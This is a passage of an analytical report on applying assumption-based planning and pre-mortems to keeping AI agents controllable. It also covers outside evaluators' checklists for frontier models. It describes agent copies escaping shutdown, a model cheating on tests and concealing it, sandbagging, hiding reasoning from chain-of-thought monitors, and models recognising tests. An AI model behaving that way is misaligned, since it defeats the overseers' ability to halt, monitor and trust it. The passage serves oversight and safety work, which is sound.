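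Dewar and colleagues call an assumption vulnerable if it has even one plausible cause of failure. This low bar is sensible because the cause that occurs may not be the one that looked most plausible. The Army's plans had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. A planner could have listed several ways for that to end, including an invasion, a request from the Europeans to leave, and pressure from American voters. The assumption failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which would not have looked like the most plausible cause.

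### Signposts that are hard to misread

A signpost has to be unambiguous, so that people agree on what it means, and genuine, meaning that nobody has arranged it to mislead them. Dewar and colleagues describe an Army workshop where participants looked for signs that the United Nations was taking over the American role of keeping international peace. The group never found a single event that would settle the matter. Even UN intervention in three of the next four conflicts would not have been enough. Signposts for technology were easier to find, because foreign armies usually demonstrate a new weapon before they field it and planners know roughly how long the interval is.

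Signposts for the ten-minute assumption are closer to the technological kind, because the developer's machines keep records. The signposts still have to be genuine. The agent's count of its copies would be a poor signpost, because the agent could miscount or misreport them. Hardware records showing which chips are busy are better, as long as the agent can't alter them.

The best person to watch a signpost may be someone outside the planning team. The Army's planners needed intelligence staff to follow foreign technology. At the coding-agent developer, the first sign of a forgotten copy might be an unexpected bill for rented machines, so someone in finance would need to know what to look for and whom to call.

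### Shaping and hedging

Dewar explains the difference between the two kinds of action using the example of an unreliable car and a dinner date on Friday. Having the car repaired before Friday is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action, because the dinner can still go ahead if the first car breaks down anyway.

Shaping actions follow fairly directly from the ways an assumption could fail, but hedging actions take more work. Dewar and colleagues recommend describing in vivid detail a world where the assumption has already failed, then asking what the organisation would need. The exercise resembles a pre-mortem, except that it starts from the failure of one named assumption rather than the whole plan.

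For the coding agent, the developer's staff might imagine a night in May. The monitor raises an alert, and the on-call team halts all 612 copies on its list within eight minutes. Files continue to leave the network. The copy responsible is on machines that another team rented in April, and nobody awake knows how to reach the rental company. Working back from that night and from similar stories about the other two causes, the staff arrive at these measures:

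| How the assumption could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team runs copies on rented machines | A bill or network record shows the model running outside the cluster | Only a central launch service can unlock the model, and it lists every copy it starts | The rental company agrees to switch off the machines at any hour on request |
| Helper copies outlast their parent | Chips are busy with a job that is not on the list | The cluster ends any job that has not renewed its permit in the last five minutes | The on-call team can cancel all the agent's passwords at once, without finding the copies |
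| The halt command becomes too slow | A routine halt takes more than seven minutes | The launch service limits the number of copies to 1,000 | One command cuts the cluster's outside connections |

The signpost for a slow halt is set at seven minutes rather than ten so that it appears while the assumption still holds. None of the hedging actions requires the team to know where every copy is, which the team would not know if the assumption had failed.

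Few organisations can take every action at once. Dewar and colleagues decide which to take now by asking how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the action would take. An action can wait if the warning would leave enough time for it, or if it would still help when started after the failure. Otherwise the organisation should consider taking it now.

A team can rent machines in an afternoon, so the developer might get no warning before a copy of the agent runs outside the cluster. If an agreement with the rental company takes three weeks to negotiate, the developer should start negotiating before the agent starts running. The limit on the number of copies can wait, because routine halts would slow down over several weeks and an engineer could impose the limit in an hour.

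Hedging can also undermine shaping. In Dewar and colleagues' example, the right shaping action on meeting a wild animal is to stand still and look fierce, but hedging by backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. The coding-agent developer could make the same mistake by giving engineers an emergency way to start the agent when the launch service is down. That hedge would protect their work, but it would also let them start copies that are not on the list.

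The developer still needs to decide what to do if any of the signposts appears. It could require the head of research to suspend overnight work until someone has found the cause. The planners should agree to this before February, while nobody is relying on the overnight work yet.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check, which the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) sets out in four steps. First, they write down their current judgement on a question. Second, they list every premise, stated or unstated, that must hold for the judgement to be right. Third, they challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. Fourth, they keep only the premises essential to the judgement and consider what circumstances or information would undermine them.

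The check starts from a judgement, whereas Dewar's method starts from a plan. The CIA offers its techniques as a way to cope with ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind, and the check produces a better-founded judgement. It has no counterpart to shaping or hedging, because intelligence analysts describe events and leave others to act on them.

Someone on the coding-agent developer's safety team might have written, "The agent is unlikely to do serious harm during internal use." A key assumptions check could well reveal the same premise, that every copy can be stopped within ten minutes, and the danger of rented machines. The analyst would then express less confidence or say what the judgement depends on, but nobody would have called the rental company.

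The check is useful before a developer has a plan to examine, or when a team has an afternoon rather than several weeks. A developer could run it when deciding whether to allow internal use at all, then apply Dewar's method to the resulting plan.

### Limits of the method, and Dewar's replies

Assumption-based planning needs a written plan that reflects hard choices. Dewar and colleagues once tried it on an Army list of desirable new equipment, drawn up without regard to cost. The results were disappointing because the list covered almost anything that could happen and so depended on nothing in particular. They concluded that planners should wait to use the method until a budget has forced them to choose. The method would work just as poorly on a policy of using an agent "responsibly, with appropriate monitoring", since no event could force a change in it. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed acknowledge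 that needing a plan can be a drawback for a new organisation. Their technique of matching statements to actions helps with half-finished plans, but a developer that improvises its internal use of a model would have to write something down first.

The results also depend on who takes part. All the experts who answered the sleeper's puzzle worked at RAND, although almost half were serving officers on assignment there. Dewar and colleagues accept that planning under great uncertainty can be only as good as the planners' insight and care, so they recommend involving different people at different steps. Finding assumptions takes people who know the organisation well, while outsiders may be better at imagining what could change. A wider group can also remove bad assumptions. The Army's concept stated that Asia would need more attention than any other region. Dewar and colleagues traced this assumption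 to one person's comment on a draft, and when they circulated it among Army planners, the planners widely rejected it.

That review also produced far more assumptions than anyone could follow closely. The researchers found 72, and Army planners suggested about three dozen more. Dewar and colleagues advise against shortening the list until after step 2, which itself removes many assumptions. If too many remain, they recommend ranking them by risk, roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing, and leaving the lowest-ranked ones for the next round of planning. They also want an organisation's leaders to take part in the cuts or authorise them, since every cut narrows the choices the leaders will later see. Postponing part of the work made sense for plans that looked 25 years ahead, but it is riskier in a six-month trial because customers may have the agent before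 the next round begins.

Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, different combinations. Dewar and colleagues therefore examine each assumption separately unless a specific combination clearly needs special attention. This is a sensible way to limit the work, but shutdown plans probably need the exception often, since their failures tend to share causes. The coding-agent developer could at least examine together any assumptions that depend on the same network, machine or person.

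Deciding which assumptions are vulnerable is largely a matter of opinion. The Army sent the list of assumptions to 36 planning units, and the 30 that replied disagreed widely about which assumptions were important and which were vulnerable. Many assumptions received at least one vote, though 13 stood out. Dewar and colleagues admit that they have no systematic procedure for matching possible events to the assumptions they would overturn. Their low bar for vulnerability helps, because people need to agree only that an event is plausible, not on how likely it is. But ranking assumptions by risk reintroduces the disagreement about likelihood. A developer is better placed than the Army was, because it can replace some of the opinions with measurements. For example, if its engineers count the jobs missing from its list of jobs each week, they have less need to vote on whether that list is complete.

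In *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, Iley and Bil criticise the method from the standpoint of engineers who maintain equipment for decades. They find no explicit step for identifying why an assumption might fail, and no continuous review after planning ends. The first objection seems inconsistent with the 1993 version of the method, in which step 2 records the distinct ways each assumption could be violated. The second is stronger, because planners use signposts to monitor assumptions already on the list, and signposts don't prompt anyone to look for new ones. The coding-agent developer could address this by repeating step 1 whenever it changes the model, the cluster or the agent's permissions.

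Iley and Bil also observe that the method targets assumptions about how the world will behave, not hopes about how the plan will perform. Dewar and colleagues focused mainly on matters the Army could control little or not at all. The ten-minute assumption is different because it depends partly on the developer's own software and staff. Shaping actions can therefore achieve more here than in the Army's exercises, where participants struggled to think of anything the Army could do about the rise of the United Nations. But planners who follow the Army's example too closely could leave out assumptions about their own competence, such as Anthropic's assumption that it had isolated its test machines.

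## Pre-mortems and what experiments show about them

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. This takes between an hour and half a day, while Dewar's method can take weeks. A pre-mortem draws on what people in the room know but have not said, whereas Dewar's method works mainly from the text of a plan. Pre-mortems are therefore well suited to assumptions that staff privately doubt, such as that the night shift would halt an expensive training run.

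### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise for project teams. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes five steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
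4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the turns continue until the team has recorded every reason.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Contractors at US nuclear sites took up the exercise soon after Klein's article appeared. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from their association, EFCOG, describes how to run it. Participants write down their reasons in silence, which can take 20 minutes, so that the most vocal members don't steer everyone else. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time so that the first speaker doesn't use up everybody's ideas. The contractors also suggest inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, and holding the session early, when naming a risk sounds less like criticism of a colleague.

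In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing algorithms for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting said in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The pre-mortem also revealed that the algorithm's developers already had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

### Why imagining failure might help

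One explanation is that people find more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain. Someone asked "What might go wrong?" can reply "Probably nothing", which doesn't answer "What went wrong?" Mitchell, Russo and Pennington tested this idea in 1989. According to Collins's review of the evidence, *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen.

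Klein's article turns this into a stronger claim, that imagining an event has occurred "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But as Collins points out, the researchers counted the reasons and did not assess their quality. Someone who lists 13 possible causes instead of 10 may have added three wrong ones. EFCOG repeats the error, citing Klein's article as evidence that the exercise improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

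The other explanation is that a pre-mortem makes it socially easier to raise problems. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* observes that a team is usually at its most harmonious when a project starts, so raising problems then "can seem obstructionist and disloyal". Once the leader has declared the project a failure, finding problems becomes the task, and Process Excellence Network quotes Klein as saying that people who do so no longer look like "a bad teammate". McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, recalls feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that they belonged. That pressure encourages people to speak up, but it may also produce some far-fetched answers.

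The evidence for the social effect is mostly testimony like this. Students judging an imaginary plan have no manager to offend, so experiments on them are little help in judging whether employees would speak more freely. Klein's procedure also protects people only partly, because they read their reasons aloud. An engineer might hesitate to say "The head of research would never have let us stop" with the head of research in the room. A facilitator could collect the answers anonymously, but it would then be harder to ask the writers to explain them.

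### What the experiments measured

The most consistent finding is that pre-mortems lower confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by making everyone change their email password within five days. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between working alone and working in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

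Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither experiment had a real outcome to compare with the students' confidence. In the 2010 study, confidence rose again once the students had thought of solutions, and it rose most in the pre-mortem group. A developer's staff could likewise leave a pre-mortem reassured by remedies that nobody has tried.

The trial that best resembles a developer's situation did measure the quality of the answers. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared pre-mortems with ordinary brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both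 creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project that had run into a serious problem its planners missed, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting that problem.

This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, because the researchers could compare the answers with what had actually happened. But 101 people make only about 20 teams. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, as brainstormers usually do, some of the advantage may have come from writing alone first rather than from imagining failure.

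Only one experiment measured how well people carried out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 Army cadets at Michigan Technological University (52 according to a later thesis on what appears to be the same experiment) worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the rest. With the pre-mortem, the teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and they took no longer overall. The challenges were short, so mistakes showed up quickly, whereas a flaw in a plan for controlling an AI system might stay hidden for months.

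The thesis also compared pre-mortems with asking people to imagine a worst case. Among 72 people evaluating their own group's plan for an engineering task, the number of reasons did not differ significantly between the two methods. Among 82 people evaluating a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The benefit of treating failure as certain may therefore depend on the plan.

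EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems of working projects at the Savannah River nuclear site. They identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session of about three hours. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 came from pre-mortems. The pre-mortems came first and so got credit for every obvious risk, which means these figures don't show that they work better than other methods. Later reviews, which went through each project activity by activity, added the other 112 risks, and about the same proportion of these were serious as of those from pre-mortems. A team that stopped after the pre-mortem would have missed about a quarter of the registered risks.

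Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that a team will act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in all, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. The average team identified 17.8 possible reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons they gave was that their games were too complex, but surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. This fits a guess by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), that a pre-mortem will usually lead a team to adjust its plan rather than abandon it. An AI developer might add a second monitor when the better response would be to stop running its agents overnight.

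None of these studies measured whether a real project turned out better because the team held a pre-mortem. That would require following many similar projects, some with a pre-mortem and some without, until they succeeded or failed. Such a study would be even harder to do for loss of control over AI, because serious failures are rare and few companies run comparable systems.

### Blaming outside causes

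A pre-mortem can also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. They predicted basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves health goals (615) or solved anagrams (85). Some imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise.

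Imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But it made them more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research.

Luck affects basketball predictions, so some of these answers were reasonable. But people who imagined success were predicting the same kind of event and mentioned outside causes less often. A bigger limitation is that the participants worked alone on personal goals, while members of a project team can challenge one another's excuses. Staff at Savannah River classed only 6% of the risks from pre-mortems as force majeure (events beyond anyone's control), although risks in the other classes could also have had outside causes.

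The bias matters for AI control because controllability assumptions are largely about the developer's own staff and machines. A pre-mortem that listed mainly hackers, regulators and rival companies would leave most of these assumptions unexamined. AI companies can also easily attribute failures to another outside cause, the race between them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes developers appealing for others to slow it down. "Our competitors forced us to hurry" might accurately explain a failure, but it doesn't identify anything the company could check beforehand.

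### A pre-mortem on loss of control

Consider again the invented coding-agent developer and its six-month internal trial. A session that began with "The project has failed" would probably produce answers about missed deadlines and poor code. The prompt needs to describe a loss of control, and because this can be more or less severe, as the title of Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, suggests, it should describe one particular outcome. But it should leave the cause open, or everyone will write down the cause that the leader has already thought of:

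> It is 31 July. Last week the coding agent spent three days doing things on our research cluster that nobody had approved. By the time we stopped it, it had copied confidential files to an outside server. Without talking, take ten minutes to write down every reason you can think of why we didn't stop it sooner. Include reasons that would be awkward to say aloud.

To turn an answer into an assumption, the staff ask what the plan was relying on that the answer shows to be false. They then word it so that somebody could check it:

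| Answer | Assumption |
|---|---|
| "I saw an alert at 2 a.m. on Saturday and left it until Monday. The last person who halted the agent over a false alarm cost 40 people a night's work, and they never let him forget it." | An on-call engineer who cannot explain an alert within 15 minutes will halt the agent, at any hour, without asking permission. |
| "The monitor raised so many false alarms in March that the platform team told it to ignore file transfers." | Nobody will reduce what the monitor checks between February and July without written approval from the head of security. |
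| "A competitor released a better agent in April. We brought our launch forward and stopped reading the overnight alerts." | If the launch date moves forward, staff will still review every overnight alert before the agent's next overnight run. |

The on-call engineer may be the only one who knows how the person who raised the false alarm was treated. A planner working through the written plan could find that somebody must be willing to halt the agent, but not that the staff had already learned to avoid halting it.

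Teams might blame outside causes less if they were asked only for causes within their power. In its guide to pre-mortems, the Alliance for Decision Education similarly tells teams to discard any scenario they can't control, such as a natural disaster. No experiment seems to have tested this rule. Applied to the three answers, it would keep the one about the ignored alert, but it might remove the one about the monitor, because the on-call team doesn't control the platform team's settings. It would probably also remove the one about the competitor. The team would then lose the assumption that staff will keep reading alerts when they are in a hurry, even though that is entirely within the company's power.

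The rule could also have done harm before Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. If someone in a pre-mortem had written "Irregular's machines had an internet connection", the team might have dismissed it as a contractor's mistake, even though Anthropic could itself have checked the connection.

Annie Duke, one of the researchers who found the bias, recommends a less drastic version. Take a Break Fate & Fortune (2024) describes it as listing up to five reasons that come from people's own decisions and up to five outside their control, which makes room for internal causes without losing the external ones. A developer could then ask of each external cause, "What were we relying on that let this hurt us?" In the example of the competitor's release, the answer would be the alerts that went unread.

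The two lists and the follow-up question also seem to be untested, but a developer could easily compare the versions. It could randomly give half its staff Klein's original prompt and the other half the two lists, then count how many checkable assumptions about the company's own conduct each group produced. The count would show whether the new wording had corrected the bias, though not which assumptions were most likely to fail.

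### Use by AI developers

No AI developer appears to have published an account of a pre-mortem on its plans for controlling its models. Developers may well hold them privately. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that structured techniques for anticipating failures were "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment", although they are common in fields such as nuclear safety and aircraft flight control.

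Researchers have proposed methods similar to the pre-mortem. *Dark Speculation* (2025) recommends writing structured stories about how frontier AI could fail and what harm would follow, partly because open-ended testing may not reveal abilities that a model conceals. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an exercise in which people spend 90 minutes, without automated help, looking for unrecorded doubts about a system's safety. They use a list of prompt words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed", which could direct them to parts of a plan that they would not think of when imagining a failure.

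A workshop described in *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) came closer to a real pre-mortem. Groups of experts chose an AI capability that would be valuable for detecting disease outbreaks, worked out how someone could misuse it, and then looked for ways to prevent this. The organisers found that participants engaged more fully with the misuse stage when they knew from the start that they would work on solutions later. The workshop was a pilot and dealt with misuse rather than loss of control, but a developer could easily copy the idea by telling staff at the start that the session will end with changes to the plan. Engineers who want the project to go ahead might then be more willing to describe its weaknesses.

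Like assumption-based planning, a pre-mortem needs a definite plan to work on. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Plans for using today's agents inside a company are definite enough, since they cover details such as who is on call and what the monitor reads. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies' safety frameworks focus mainly on what models can do and how they tend to behave. A company could therefore follow such a framework closely and never ask whether an engineer would be reluctant to halt an agent at two in the morning.

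## Questions that outside evaluators put to developers

An engineer who would not criticise the head of research in a pre-mortem might do so in a private conversation with an outsider. Outside evaluators also need information from developers to interpret their own tests. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, bases its conclusions partly on how a model performs in its tests. Those results could mislead if the developer had trained the model in a way that taught it to hide its abilities, or had withheld a tool that makes it far more capable. METR can't find this out from the tests alone, so it lists the assumptions its conclusion depends on in what it calls an assurance checklist, and asks the developer about each one.

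The listed assumptions are METR's, but developers often share them. For example, if a model's written reasoning hides its intentions, both METR's tests and the developer's monitoring become less reliable.

### How the checklist works

The fullest public account of a checklist comes from 2025, when Anthropic wrote a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked the argument:

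1. METR listed the assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing for its assessment.
2. Anthropic stated whether it could confirm each one and briefly explained its answer.
3. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers.
4. METR requested more detail on five topics, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors.
5. METR sought interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation.

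Steps 3 and 5 both use the staff's knowledge. An evaluator that wants to do both should hold the interviews first, because employees have to read the answers to correct them, and an interview is most informative with someone who hasn't read them.

### Ten assumptions about a model

The checklist for Anthropic had ten main items, one of which had four parts. They served four purposes:

| Purpose | What METR asked Anthropic to confirm |
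|---|---|
| Training | No training had silently reduced the abilities under assessment. Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception, scheming or similar behaviour in its chain of thought, or directly trained the chain of thought to win human approval. |
| Hidden reasoning | The model did not do an especially large amount of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. Anthropic knew of no reason why the chain of thought would look misleadingly clear or innocent. |
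| Withheld capability | Nobody had seen the model, or any earlier version from its training, underperform on purpose or try to mislead evaluators. |
| Access | METR could read the original chain of thought and not a summary. It had the tools and information to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen. |

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and a monitor can't read the computation the model does before producing each one. If that computation were enough for a model to work out that it was being tested and should hold back, its chain of thought might never mention this. In the item about computation, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had no particular reason to believe the computation was enough. A developer would probably find that harder to confirm now, since AISI has found that recent models can solve much longer problems without writing out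 their working.

Anthropic had to confirm two things for the item on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance: that nobody had seen the behaviour, and that the company had run monitoring that "should be expected to detect" it. Without the second requirement, a developer that had never looked could truthfully say that it had seen nothing. Several other items lack this protection, because the developer has to confirm only that it knows of no reason for doubt. It can do so honestly whether it searched thoroughly or not at all, and only its brief explanation might show how much it searched.

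All ten items concern the model or METR's access to it. None covers whether staff could find every running copy, who may order a halt, or how long a halt would take. The items are therefore relevant to the assumption "we would notice in time" but barely to "we can shut it down". An evaluator whose conclusion relied on a shutdown would need to add items such as "In the past three months, staff have halted an agent at night, without warning, within ten minutes."

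### The answer that changed

One of Anthropic's answers was about training pressure on the chain of thought, meaning anything in training that rewards or penalises what a model writes there. Such pressure may teach the model to hide its intentions.

Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details about its extent, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its risk report and later published information about how it had dealt with such pressures in three of its models. The mistake seems to have come from miscommunication inside the company, not from an attempt to mislead METR.

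The corrected answer weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. The company had reasoned that Opus 4 was unlikely to be hiding bad motives, because it would have had to work out how to hide them without writing down any of that reasoning. METR replied that the model might not need to plan this, because training could have made it leave these motives out by habit, especially if there had been pressure on the chain of thought. METR became slightly less confident in Anthropic's conclusion but still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

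If METR had simply filed Anthropic's first answer, the checklist would have preserved a false belief and made it look more official. The answer was corrected because METR asked "how much?" and someone at Anthropic checked. METR had also asked for employees to be able to read the answers, but it credits its request for details with prompting the investigation. The word "negligible" may have contributed to the problem, because it gives no amount. It would be better to ask for the share of training in which the chain of thought could affect the model's score, and for the name of the person who had checked.

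This is a single case, and METR has not published the other answers, so outsiders cannot tell how often a second question would have changed one. But the whole review took only about ten weeks, and it corrected an assumption that Anthropic might otherwise have carried into its next risk report.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had introduced the checklist a little earlier, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its tests and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

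In November 2025, METR used a checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and this time METR published a table that set its assumptions beside summaries of OpenAI's assertions. Three of the five rows, paraphrased, show how the two can differ:

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information. | There was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, and nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities. |
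| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know. | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically. |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage safety, security or the gathering of evidence at OpenAI. | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. |

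The assertions are narrower than the assumptions. Ruling out "direct" pressure does not rule out the indirect pressure that can come from grading a model's answers. "Some human oversight" could mean an engineer who approves every action or one who skims a log once a week. OpenAI gave METR more details than the table shows, so the gaps may be smaller than they look. Publishing the two columns together at least lets readers see where to ask further questions.

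METR could partly test some of these statements. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. It had no comparable way to check what OpenAI let the model do internally. METR says it did not independently verify OpenAI's assertions and assumed they were true.

METR had little time to check OpenAI's answers. It sent the checklist on November 5, received answers to the most critical parts on November 10, and gave OpenAI a draft of its findings on November 14. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. A developer is still learning about its model at this stage, so it should date its answers and have to tell the evaluator if any stop being true.

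Evaluators then began asking about companies as well as single models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to regularly assess the risk that each developer might lose control of its AI systems, based partly on information requested from the developers. In June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to the main claims in a questionnaire that METR had written for a pilot of such an assessment, and told METR about incidents during the model's internal use.

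By then METR's own tests had become much less informative. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR measures ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither estimate, so it relied partly on its long-term trend and partly on scores from OpenAI to judge the model's abilities. As tests become less reliable, evaluators depend more on what developers tell them.

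OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, and OpenAI had reported this. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it thought OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitors. According to METR, an evaluation before release could not settle this, since an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

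The Hugging Face break-in came the following month, in research work outside the main focus of OpenAI's monitoring. Because the responsible leaders had not yet understood what the messages between agents meant, OpenAI could have answered every question honestly in June and still left out the most important warning. Evaluators might have learned of it by asking the company, "Which workloads do your monitors not cover?" and asking the people who watch the agents, "What have you seen lately that you can't explain?"

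### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic in 2026

METR has usually accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it had two main disagreements.

METR noted that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios to find out whether Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals, and that the model might recognise these scenarios as tests. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model noticed it was being tested and how this changed its behaviour.

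The other was that Anthropic had not convincingly shown what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none thought so. But three had originally answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then counted them all as saying no.

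METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found more problems with the survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so the result would have been the same if all 16 had privately put the chance at 45%. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, and METR criticised the company for counting this as a no. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. Even so, contacting only the worried respondents could change the result in only one direction.

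METR concluded that the evidence in this section of the report was inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low only because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. In its review of the sabotage report, METR also drew some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence from public use doesn't exist yet when a developer decides whether to release a model or to let staff use it before release.

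Follow-up questions were useful again in the sabotage review, where METR asked more than two dozen. Some of Anthropic's replies resolved METR's concerns, while others revealed mistakes. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks, although Anthropic's staff then did a basic check of those. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious side task, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

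Anthropic revised the sabotage report in response, and METR withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR still recommends reading its review of the original version. The original report is a better guide to the company's unexamined assumptions because it shows what the company believed before anyone outside had questioned it.

By the autumn, the disagreement extended to whether a capability threshold had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

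### Trust, access and the right to veto

These reviews depend on developers' good faith, and readers can check little for themselves. METR has published the ten assumptions it put to Anthropic in 2025 but not the company's answers, so if an assumption turns out to have been false, outsiders won't know whether Anthropic had confirmed it. The table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is better in this respect because it records OpenAI's assertions, though only in summary.

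Developers also review METR's work before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review. For the two reviews of its February 2026 reports, it had the right to veto publication, though METR reports only one small rewording to protect confidential information. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight. The published reviews can't show how often companies use such powers, because a vetoed review would never appear. Anthropic did allow METR to say publicly that the 2026 reviews were under way, so people might have noticed if one had not been published.

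In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". This could help with verification, since evaluators can look at records instead of relying on written answers. But such access also makes publication harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers had to trust its judgement on the rest.

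Deep access is also not yet standard. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, because METR had agreed to the review before the new arrangement. Anthropic again had a veto and made no redactions.

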